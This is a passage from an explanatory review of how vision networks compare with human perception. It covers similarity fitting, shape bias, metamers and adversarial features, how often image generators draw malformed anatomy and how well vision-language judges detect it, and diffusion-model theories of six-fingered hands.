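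These gains suggest that the human groupings are useful in themselves and that the original training tasks don't reward networks enough for learning them. But a network can imitate similarity judgements without acquiring human concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the judgements may differ between cultures and contradict one another, and that perfect agreement with them may not be desirable in a practical system.

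### When the best fit is the wrong network

The result for the teacher could mean that SigLIP already contained most of the information people use. It could also mean that W is flexible enough to make many networks appear to match human judgments. A layer with 1,000 units gives W a million adjustable numbers, and in the fox example, changing only two numbers reversed the network's answer.

Avitan and Golan tested whether fitted scores can identify the right network when the answer is known. They took 20 vision networks and fitted a W for each to 4.5 million human choices. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as people show. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to these choices, including the one that generated them, and tested them on new images. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

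With a few thousand triplets, the network that had generated the data scored highest less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 triplets the figure was still below 50%, and with 4.2 million it was below 80%. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the scores carry information, but the errors were systematic. One version of CLIP repeatedly scored highest when other networks had generated the data. Networks that W had to change a great deal were the hardest to identify. Restricting every network to 500 dimensions, so that each had the same number of adjustable values, didn't help.

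Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify the right network, but the networks then predicted human choices less well. In a real experiment the problem could be worse, because the choices come from the human brain, which isn't one of the candidate networks.

The objection applies to claims that one network is more like human vision than another because, after fitting, it better predicts people's judgments. It doesn't affect the low coarse scores of the original networks, which weren't fitted to people, or the practical benefits of retraining. Avitan and Golan suggest testing on images chosen to make the networks disagree, since adding more of the usual triplets helps less and less.

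### Training on eight classes

If networks neglect broad categories because their training tasks don't reward them, training on broad categories alone might improve their agreement with people. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tried this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, using 2 to 64 classes. They made two classes by finding the direction along which CLIP's vectors for the ImageNet photographs vary most and splitting the photographs in half along it. Splitting them along the next two directions as well gave eight classes. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict these labels.

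Mehta and Bonner compared networks with people without any fitting, which avoids Avitan and Golan's objection. They computed how different each pair of THINGS objects was in the network and in a summary of the human choices, then correlated the two rankings. A small convolutional network trained on the eight classes matched the human choices more closely than the same design trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and more closely than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Networks trained on coarse labels with about 1% of the training images still matched the human choices more closely than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

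The eight labels came from CLIP, so CLIP's knowledge could explain the new network's success. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These labels also produced more agreement than the 1,000 classes, though slightly less than the CLIP labels did. Labels based on raw pixel values worked poorly, so coarse labels help only if they divide images sensibly.

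The measure favours training on broad categories. Most pairs drawn from 1,854 assorted objects belong to different broad categories, so a network can score well by separating animals from food and vehicles even if it distinguishes poorly among animals. The eight-class network did better for 82% of individual objects, but that figure has the same emphasis because it compares each object with all the others. A test like the fine triplets in Levels would show how much training on coarse labels impairs finer distinctions. Mehta and Bonner agree that people need more than a handful of broad distinctions to recognise specific things.

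### Similarity in context

All these comparisons treat the similarity of two pictures as fixed, but people's judgements change with what else is in view. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no other information, the canoe and the cart can be grouped as vehicles, leaving the dog as the odd one out. If a deer is also shown, people group the dog with the horse and leave out the canoe.

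Born and colleagues add a matrix A that depends on the context picture c:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

When the deer is present, A_c gives more weight to what the animal pictures share and less to what the vehicles share. This weighting predicted human choices up to 15% better than a version that ignored context. It improved predictions for both the original networks and those that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained.

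Context is especially important in the human data, however, because people in the original experiment saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and selected the two most like it. Born and colleagues converted each trial into six triplets, each containing the two selected pictures and one rejected picture, but not the central one. A network that wasn't shown the deer was therefore missing the picture that people had been told to match, and would have done badly even if it organised animals and vehicles exactly as people do. The example still shows that no single arrangement of objects can reproduce every human judgement, so some disagreement in the other studies may come from the missing context.

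### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, fur, colour and background all suggest the same answer. In a cue-conflict image, shape and texture suggest different answers. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories, using a program that repaints one image in the texture of another. In one, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People and networks had to choose one of the 16 categories for each image.

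The shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. Both networks recognise cats well in ordinary photographs, so this large difference from people could not be seen from their accuracy on photographs.

A network's bias toward shape over texture depends heavily on its training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%. Later networks reached high scores without training on repainted images. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported 87% in 2023 for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. In the same year, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported 99% for Imagen, a diffusion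 model that they used as a classifier. They added noise to each image, had the model remove it using a description of each category in turn, and chose the category whose description gave the smallest error.

Training with language can also change shape bias, as Sanders and colleagues mention. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models that accept images and text, and found that changing only the wording of a question moved the models' shape bias between 49% and 72%. The score therefore partly reflects how a model uses its features, not just which features it has.

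A high score also doesn't mean that a network recognises these images well, because the formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others has a shape bias of 25%. So does a network that gives 1 shape answer, 3 texture answers and 96 others, although it has recognised almost nothing.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the 2018 conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a choice between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network relies on either. Instead, they suppressed shape, texture or colour in photographs and recorded how much the accuracy of people and networks fell. Convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the small contours that survive when the overall outline is broken up. Newer designs, including ConvNeXt and vision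 transformers, and networks trained with modern methods relied on it much less.

The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Elephant skin is full of small creases and edges, so a network that relies on local shape could label the repainted cat "elephant" without using texture in any narrower sense. In both experiments, older convolutional networks rely less on an object's overall outline than people do. A network that relies on local shape could also recognise a hand from fingertips and creases without using the number of fingers or how they join the palm.

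Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images rely more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. The cues a network uses seem to depend on what distinguishes the classes in its training data, so networks probably don't have a general preference for texture.

### Images with the same activations

Researchers use cue-conflict images to test a difference they already suspect. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead used metamers, which don't require a guess in advance. Two images are metamers for a network if they differ but produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer. The term comes from colour vision, where two different mixtures of light can look identical to people.

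Metamers exist because layers discard information. A unit that adds two pixel values outputs 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), so a later layer that receives only this output can't tell them apart. A network that recognises objects has to discard a lot of information, since it should give the same answer when a cat moves or the light changes. If it discards the same information as people do, its metamers for a photograph of a cat should still look like a cat to people.

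To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels until one layer's activations matched those for a photograph. They checked that the match was close and that the network gave both images the same label. Then they asked people to classify the metamers.

People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but often not those made from late layers, many of which looked like noise or meaningless patterns. The same was true for supervised and self-supervised networks, and for networks trained on much larger datasets, including CLIP. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't solve the problem. A network can therefore have a more human shape bias and still respond the same way to images that look obviously different to people.

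Late-layer metamers resemble the speckled images from feature visualisation without regularisers, and they raise the same worry about images unlike anything in the training data. But people can recognise metamers from early layers, and they also found metamers easier to recognise when they came from adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately perturbed images, though these were still harder to recognise than photographs. How recognisable the metamers are therefore depends at least partly on what each network has learned. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network.

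### Perturbations that predict the label

Metamers look different to people but produce the same response in a network. Adversarial examples do the reverse, because barely visible changes to an image alter the network's response. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes often contain real information about the classes, which people don't use. Another explanation is that the changes exploit meaningless flaws in the network.

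Their definition is for a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most harmful small change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the product of an image's label y and a feature's value f(x) averages 0.3, and a barely visible change to each image can lower it by 0.5. The feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can bring the average down to −0.2. Training still rewards the network for using the feature, because the loss measures only how well the network classifies the training images.

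Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each image in a training set until a network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so most of the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these images correctly classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. In a harder version, every dog received the same wrong label, so a dog's visible features consistently predicted the wrong class. A network trained on those images still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly.

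The new network had never seen a recognisable cat consistently labelled "cat", so it must have learned from the small changes. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. Others may not. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran described a way to make adversarial examples that fool a network but are no use for training a new one to recognise the classes.

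The claim that people don't use these patterns also needs qualifying. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, each changed to make networks give a different wrong answer. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people chose the one changed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when neither looked anything like a cat. People had unlimited time to decide, and the effect remained when no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

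So people are somewhat sensitive to what the networks pick up, but a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from calling a vase a cat. As with the rocks, the experiment suggests that people and networks share some of these cues but give them very different weight.

### Agreement on one set of images and not another

Agreement is always an average over a particular set of images. Suppose one rule identifies cats by their outline and another by their fur, and the two give the same answer for 980 out of 1,000 photographs. The 20 exceptions might be hairless cats or cats hidden behind furniture. On cue-conflict images, where every cat outline has some other animal's skin, the same two rules never agree. Both results are correct, and they differ because photographs rarely separate outline from fur.

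Training also can't distinguish between the two rules if fur and outline predict the label equally well on the training photographs. The loss is the same for both, so other influences, such as which cue is easier to learn, determine which rule the network learns. People learned about cats under different conditions and with different goals, so there is little reason to expect them to rely on the same cue as the network when both cues fit the training photographs equally well.

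The constructed images can also exaggerate the difference. Attackers and researchers search a vast number of possible images for the few that produce disagreement, and a camera may never produce anything like them. The 98% figure is the better guide for sorting holiday photographs, but the unusual images matter more for deciding whether a network has the concept "cat", because people easily apply the concept to drawings, statues and repainted cats. A cat with an elephant's skin is a fairer test of this than a late-layer metamer, because people can still recognise the cat. They recognise nothing in the metamer, and the evidence against the network is that it still classifies it as a cat.

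Neither design has revealed much so far about how people and networks judge structure. The THINGS triplets contain different objects, so nobody needs to count parts to find the odd one out. Cue-conflict images keep the outline of the original animal, with its usual number of legs. A more direct test would be a triplet of hands that match in skin, pose and lighting, one with six fingers.

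## How often generated images show malformed anatomy

Image generators produce six-fingered hands without being asked to, so researchers can use these errors to study how networks handle structure instead of drawing examples themselves. An anatomical artefact is a body part in a generated image that is malformed, missing, duplicated or wrongly joined. The measured rate of these artefacts depends on the generator, what it has to draw, what counts as an artefact, and who or what checks the images.

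### Kinds of artefact

*Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sorts anatomical artefacts into four types. Proliferation means extra parts, such as a sixth finger or a third arm, or a part in the wrong place. Absence means a part is missing, not just hidden by the pose or viewpoint. Deformation covers wrong shapes and proportions, such as overlong fingers or uneven eyes. Fusion means parts merge, as when two fingers become one or a hand sinks into a face, another person or an object.

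Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, sort anatomical errors by body part. Their label for hands covers wrong numbers of fingers and joints bent at impossible angles, and limbs, feet, trunks, faces and postures have separate labels. For animals, they use labels for misshapen limbs, for heads with misplaced or badly proportioned eyes and ears, and for postures that don't suit the species.

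A hand with a sixth finger has too many parts, and a hand with fused fingers has parts joined wrongly, while a distorted face may have all its parts in the right order. These differences matter for judging structure, but they are hard to label. Three annotators checked each of Ma and colleagues' 4,700 images, and they did not agree on the type of 33% of the distorted regions. For example, a stump with three fingertips could reasonably count as absence, deformation or fusion.

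Both groups also set rules for borderline cases. Ma and colleagues told annotators to try strange poses themselves and accept any they could hold. They also had annotators skip blurred regions and be more lenient with anime, which often leaves out finger joints. Wang and colleagues' annotators marked only flaws they could spot within three seconds. The resulting rates therefore cover obvious artefacts but not every anatomical mistake.

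People still disagree about many images. For *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) had ten people check 600 images for malformed hands. Their agreement averaged 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The majority marked only 62% of the images that earlier annotators had marked. Annotators often disagreed about small, blurred or partly hidden hands, stylised pictures and scenes with many hands. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the annotators.

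### The largest count by people

In a study by Wang and colleagues, annotators labelled 343,269 generated images and found at least one artefact of some kind in about half of them (169,501). Six public generators and an internal one produced the images from 50,000 prompts. Users of an image generator had written 23,000 of the prompts, a language model wrote another 23,000 by combining subjects and styles, and 4,000 were specifically about people.

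The rate was 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev, 42.1% for Midjourney, 42.7% for FLUX.1-schnell, 51.5% for Kolors 1.0, 58.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3. These figures include misshapen objects and solid things that pass through each other, so they are not rates of anatomical artefacts alone.

Human anatomy was the most frequent problem. It affected 104,289 images, which is 61.5% of those with an artefact and 30% of the whole collection, which includes pictures without people. Annotators marked malformed hands in 54,114 images. They gave another 42,327 a general label for several human artefacts at once, and many of these probably had malformed hands too. Problems with faces (8,581), feet (4,604) and limbs (3,638) were much less common. Animal artefacts appeared in 23,464 images, and 20,932 of those involved limbs.

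The annotation rules may partly explain the low count for faces. Annotators usually recorded only the two most obvious problems in an image, so a slightly distorted face could go unrecorded if a hand and a chair looked worse.

### One generator, many rates

Several studies have measured how often FLUX.1-dev, a generator released in 2024, produces malformed anatomy, and their results vary widely. One of these studies, *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), introduces a test called HAF-Bench. It has 500 prompts, 100 each for individual body parts, meaningful gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and whole bodies.

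HAF-Bench uses Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), as an automated judge. It instructs the model to flag only severe and obvious artefacts, ignore people in the background, and pass the image if unsure.

Wang and colleagues' automated test, MagicBench, has 800 prompts, of which 300 are about people. Its judge, MagicAssessor, is a vision-language model trained on their labelled images. The score for each kind of artefact is

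score = 100 · (1 − N_artefact / N)

where N is the number of images and N_artefact is the number flagged. A score of 46 therefore means that the judge flagged 54% of the images.

| Test of FLUX.1-dev | Judge | Images with an artefact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mixed subjects, all artefacts | People | 37.0 |
| MagicBench, prompts about people | MagicAssessor | 54 |
| HAF-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.7 |
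| HAF-Bench | People | 45.2 |
| Li and colleagues, descriptions of performers | Gemini 3 Pro | 22.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, prompts about people | A network trained to mark distorted regions | More than 50 |

Part of the variation comes from the prompts. With the same judge, the rate was 41.7% on HAF-Bench but 22.3% on 1,250 descriptions of acrobatics, cosplay, dance, drama and film scenes. Many HAF-Bench prompts require hands to touch, hold or signal something, so the hands have to be visible and in an exact position.

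Generators can also avoid artefacts by leaving out difficult parts. Wang and colleagues noticed that some tended to hide hands or omit the subject, so they ended every prompt with an instruction to include the complete subject. They then used another model to check that the subject was present, and counted an image without it as having an artefact. The check doesn't seem to require both hands to be visible, though, so a generator that hides hands would still have an advantage. Wang and colleagues also suspect that FLUX.1-dev does well partly because it tends to produce stable, common poses, while the newer Seedream 3.0 makes richer pictures with more opportunities for error.

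### One person, two people and a crowd

The number of people in a picture makes the largest difference to how often artefacts appear. The table shows the percentage of images with an artefact for six of the 14 generators on MagicBench, calculated from their scores. Each percentage is based on about 100 images.

| Generator | One person | Two people | Several people | One animal | Several animals |
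|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 3.0 | 7 | 74 | 96 | 11 | 95 |
| Qwen-Image | 9 | 66 | 92 | 17 | 93 |
| GPT-image-1 | 16 | 56 | 91 | 4 | 91 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 20 | 57 | 84 | 15 | 89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 22 | 66 | 92 | 26 | 90 |
| SDXL | 31 | 79 | 92 | 17 | 94 |

The extra hands in a picture with more people explain only part of the increase in artefacts. If each person drawn by GPT-image-1 independently had a 16% chance of an artefact, the rate for two people would be 1 − 0.84², or 29%. The measured rate was 56%. For Seedream 3.0, the same calculation gives 14%, against a measured 74%. The prompts for two people ask for interactions such as talking or working together, so bodies are more likely to touch and overlap. Each person also takes up a smaller part of the image.

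### How far to trust the judges

On Wang and colleagues' labelled test images, MagicAssessor had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.62 for human anatomy. This means that about 90% of the images it flagged really had an anatomical artefact, but it missed about 38% of the images that had one.

GPT-image-1, an OpenAI generator, scored 45 out of 100 for people on MagicBench, so the judge flagged 55% of its images. If the same precision and recall applied, the true rate would be

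0.55 × 0.90 / 0.62 ≈ 0.80

and the score should have been about 20. However, the same recall can't apply to every group of images. A judge with a recall of 0.62 would flag only 62% of images even if every one had an artefact, unless it also flagged many sound ones. Yet MagicAssessor flagged 91% of GPT-image-1's pictures of several people. It must either notice more artefacts in crowds than in its test images or raise many false alarms there. The first is plausible, because a crowd usually offers several artefacts to notice.

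GPT-image-1's score of 45 is therefore only a rough indication that artefacts are common. It also isn't meaningfully different from FLUX.1-dev's score of 46, because with 300 images per model, chance alone could move either score by about six points. The animal figures are even less reliable, because MagicAssessor's precision for animals was only 0.58.

On HAF-Bench, people found more artefacts than Gemini 3 Pro did. The difference was small for FLUX.1-dev (45.2% against 41.7%) and larger for SDXL, a generator from 2023 (97.5% against 87.3%). Li and colleagues report that Gemini's judgements matched people's in 82% of cases. That figure combines decisions about single images with comparisons between two images, so it doesn't show how often Gemini is right about a single image.

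An unreliable judge can also change how generators rank. Ma and colleagues tested four generators on 500 prompts, half written by a language model and half by users. Nearly half of the images had distorted anatomy, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the only generator below 50%. In Wang and colleagues' count, Stable Diffusion 3.5 did much worse than FLUX.1-dev. An expert who checked 50 images per generator found that Ma and colleagues' judge was right about nearly 80% of them, so its errors could easily have reversed a close ranking. Wang and colleagues' count is better evidence for the ranking because people labelled every image, although it also includes artefacts in objects.

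### Whether malformed anatomy has become rare

In pictures of one person from generators available in 2025, obvious anatomical artefacts had become fairly uncommon but not rare. MagicAssessor flagged artefacts in 7% of such pictures from Seedream 3.0, 9% from Qwen-Image and 16% from GPT-image-1, and it probably missed some. The prompts asked for a complete person doing something, so head-and-shoulders portraits, which have no hands to draw, would probably have artefacts less often. In pictures of two people, even the best of the 14 generators produced artefacts about half the time. With several people, every generator produced them at least 80% of the time.

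These rates don't show how common the problem is in generators released in 2026. Li and colleagues used HAF-Bench (2026) on generators from 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made about 13,000 images for *SALART-VQA* with newer generators, mainly Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein], to find examples of conspicuous artefacts. Imagen 4 produced the fewest structural defects, and the artefacts they kept from Midjourney were mostly in hands and limbs.

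Zhang and colleagues' final set contains 356 such images, but dividing 356 by 13,000 would not give an artefact rate, because they chose difficult scenes, such as bodies behind barriers or in contact with one another, and then kept only simple pictures with one clear artefact. They also added 30 images from an older collection. They separately show an image from ChatGPT Image 2 that looks plausible overall but has several irregular regions. Recent generators therefore still produce malformed details, but one example can't show how often. Pictures of six-fingered hands in the press can't show this either, because nobody reports the images that came out right.

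### Whether vision-language models notice

Most vision-language models overlook anatomical artefacts when simply asked to look for them. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o flagged 22% of the images with a human artefact and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47%, with a precision of about 0.7 to 0.75. A small version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL flagged 14%, and a larger version flagged 3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to call an image normal. Ma and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-4o reported five fingers on a hand with six clearly visible.

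Burgess and colleagues argue that such models can already detect these artefacts and mainly need better instructions. Their system leaves the model's weights unchanged and asks a separate question about each kind of artefact, such as a missing arm or a distorted face. It shows the model the whole image and a close-up of each person. Each question comes with ten labelled examples that resemble the image, including near-identical pairs in which only one image has the artefact. A program also tries different wordings, some of which encourage the model to flag an artefact even when its confidence is low.

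Across five datasets, this raised recall from 0.44 to 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.14 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. On the images from Wang and colleagues, removing the examples lowered GPT-4o's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.82 to 0.36.

The improvement is smaller than the recall suggests, because about two thirds of the test images had an artefact. A judge that flagged every image would have had a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.68 and an F1 of about 0.81. With the full system, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average F1 was 0.82. Its precision of 0.76 implies that it flagged roughly 60% of the images without artefacts, compared with about 20% before. The system made Gemini somewhat better at telling the two groups apart, but much of the extra recall came from flagging more images of both kinds.

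### Naming the artefact

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that flags an image has noticed the actual artefact. For each of 475 images with a conspicuous artefact, the model answers four separate questions: whether there is an artefact, which part of the picture it affects, which of four boxes contains it, and which description fits it. The last three questions also offer "none of these" as an answer. The artefacts include impossible reflections and garbled text as well as malformed bodies.

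The model also answers the same questions about 356 real photographs, for which the correct answers are "no" and "none of these". For another 119 images, the researchers took a generated picture and had a program redraw one body part until it was malformed. The model answers the last three questions about both the original and the redrawn version, and "none of these" is correct for the original.

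The table gives results for four of the 20 models, all of them available by spring 2026, and for people.

| | Notices the artefact (%) | All four answers right (%) | Finds no artefact in real photographs (%) | Answers "none" to all three questions about the unedited generated image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 53.3 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 32.6 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
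| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected nearly every artefact but also reported artefacts in half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 reported none in real photographs, but only because it almost never reported any. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best balance between detection and false alarms on the first question, but it answered all four questions correctly for only a third of the images.

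People's near-perfect scores reflect how the researchers chose the images. They kept an image only if three reviewers agreed on the artefact, its location and its description, so the models' failures were on images that people find easy. In Burgess and colleagues' study, people disagreed much more about less carefully selected images of hands.

### What noticing shows about structure

A model that doesn't report a sixth finger may still represent it. Zhang and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.5-397B whether each image had an artefact, then tested it on the affected part, the box and the description. For images with an artefact, it got those last three answers right 27.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. It got all four right only 12.6% of the time, so for about 15% of these images it identified the artefact correctly but also answered that there was none. Low recall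 can therefore come from a bias towards answering that an image has no fault, and it is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation of a hand's structure.

A correct "yes" is also weak evidence that a network has the concept. Models were instructed to treat real photographs as free of artefacts, so a model could do well on the first question by recognising the general look of generated images, without examining any hands. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done something similar. It answered all four questions correctly for 96% of the real photographs, but consistently judged "none of these" to be right for only one of the 119 unedited generated images. Some of those images may have had other small flaws, but people almost always rejected the suggested artefacts.

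A judge trained on generated images could learn a different shortcut. Correct hands are scarce in such images, and Wang and colleagues worried that MagicAssessor would learn to treat any visible hand as an artefact, so they added extra examples of correct hands. Without these examples, its recall for human anatomy fell from 0.62 to 0.56, while its precision stayed at 0.90. If the judge had been flagging every hand, its precision should have been lower, so the experiment doesn't show that it had learned the shortcut.

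A model would give better evidence of structure if it identified the extra finger on one hand and accepted an otherwise identical hand with five fingers. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the extra finger fairly often, but it never answered all three questions correctly for an unedited generated image. Even passing both parts would show only that the tested model represents finger number, because the generator that drew the hand is usually a different network.

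A few models can both interpret and generate images. Wang and colleagues suggest that combining the two abilities may reduce artefacts, because such models had the highest score in every category of MagicBench. But two of these models, Janus-Pro and Show-o, had the lowest overall scores, so the combination doesn't reliably produce better anatomy.

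## Why image generators get hands and limbs wrong

Almost every hand in a generator's training photographs has five fingers, so a generated hand with six is very unlikely to be copied from them. Some researchers attribute the error to how the network estimates noise, and others to the photographs. Several groups have found ways to repair hands, which gives some indication of what the generator had learned.

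### The score

The noise estimate that a diffusion model makes at every step also gives the score, which is the direction of change that makes the image more probable fastest:

s(xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the noisy image xₜ among all images with that amount of noise, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. The minus sign means that following the score removes noise.

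For a fixed set of training images, the ideal score has an exact formula:

s(xₜ) = Σᵢ Wᵢ · (√ᾱₜ · x⁽ⁱ⁾ − xₜ) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

Each term pulls the noisy image towards one training image, x⁽ⁱ⁾, and Wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image came from x⁽ⁱ⁾. As the noisy image gets closer to one training image, that image's Wᵢ grows and its pull gets stronger, so the process ends at an exact copy of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a network that learned the score function perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images.

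A network can generate a new picture of a hand, whether normal or six-fingered, only because it fails to learn the ideal score. A good explanation of extra fingers has to show why the network still gets skin, nails and lighting right but gets the number of fingers wrong.

### Values between the training values

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to generate single numbers instead of images. The training data was 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with nothing in between. When they generated 100 million new numbers, some fell in the gaps between these clusters, or modes. They call this mode interpolation.

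A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the clean value is always exactly 1 or exactly 2, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noisy value is 1.45, a clean value of 1 is about 150 times as likely as 2, so the best estimate is 1.01. If the noisy value is 1.55, the best estimate is 1.99. The estimate must therefore rise almost all the way from 1 to 2 while the noisy value changes by only 0.1, and the rise gets steeper as the noise shrinks. Neural networks tend to learn gentler slopes. If a network estimates 1.4 instead of 1.01, the next step leaves the value in the gap between 1 and 2.

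The experiments support this account. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score instead of the network's estimate, no numbers fell in the gaps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made numbers between it and its neighbour much rarer, and so did training on more data. With 25 clusters in a square grid, stray points appeared only between nearest neighbours. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) varied the smoothness directly by penalising large weights during training. A stronger penalty gave a smoother score and more stray numbers. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from the same explanation and tries to sharpen the score between clusters.

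### Two squares and six fingers

It is harder to say what lies "between" two images. Aithal and colleagues made a set of black-and-white pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing, and none appeared twice in one picture. A model trained on these pictures generated the same shape twice in about 5% of its own.

The model drew two white squares, whereas averaging the pixels of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom gives two grey ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's activations. They mapped a middle layer's activations in two dimensions and found the two-square pictures between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. But a picture with squares in both places would probably have something in common with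 each group however it was produced, so the map is only weak evidence that interpolation is the cause.

They then trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, from a collection covering 190 people. The model generated some hands with missing fingers and others with as many as eight. Of the generated images that the researchers sorted manually, 88 had five fingers and 40 did not. They compare the extra fingers to the extra squares, which is plausible because an image partway between two hands with differently placed fingers might show fingers in both sets of places. However, they didn't identify which training images any six-fingered hand falls between, so the evidence for mode interpolation is much stronger for single numbers than for hands.

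At each step, the program can also predict the finished image from the current noisy one. This prediction kept changing late in the process for the malformed hands but settled for the normal ones. Discarding images with unstable predictions removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the others. Applying this filter to the sorted images would leave about 8 malformed hands and 71 normal ones, lowering the error rate from 31% to 10%. A prediction can be unstable without the network representing the number of fingers, although Aithal and colleagues describe the result as models knowing when they hallucinate.

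### Distant parts settled separately

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation depends on how far apart two parts of an image can be and still influence each other. Their theory covers convolutional networks without attention and assumes that the change to each pixel depends only on a small window around it (locality). It also assumes that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, except near the image's border, where the padding provides information about position.

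The best score that any network could compute under these constraints has a formula like the ideal one, except that it compares each window with windows from the training images instead of comparing whole images. A patch near the top left can then move towards part of one training image while a distant patch moves towards part of another. The result is a mosaic whose neighbouring patches fit together, but the whole may not match any training image.

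The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal score can produce only those two images. With windows of three by three pixels, the local score can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the same colour as the majority of its window, and there are a huge number of such patterns.

The theory predicts that its formula and a trained network will produce the same picture from the same starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli compared the two on small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They first set the size of the window at each stage to match the trained networks, and the formula needed no other training. For a typical image, the formula accounted for 89% to 96% of the variation in the network's pixel values, depending on the network and the kind of image. For faces, a version of the formula that took patches only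 from the same position in the training images matched one network better, probably because eyes and mouths are usually in similar places.

The networks trained on clothes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these errors to the shrinking windows, which start large but are less than about five pixels across near the end, in images about 30 pixels across. By then, two regions that could each become a trouser leg are too far apart to affect each other directly.

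A simple calculation shows why this leads to wrong counts. Suppose a generated hand has six places where a finger could go, and the network fills each one independently with probability 5/6. The average number of fingers is exactly five, but the number on any one hand varies:

| Fingers | Calculation | Share of hands |
|---|---|---|
| Six | (5/6)⁶ | 33% |
| Five | 6 · (5/6)⁵ · (1/6) | 40% |
| Four | 15 · (5/6)⁴ · (1/6)² | 20% |
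| Three or fewer | the remainder | 6% |

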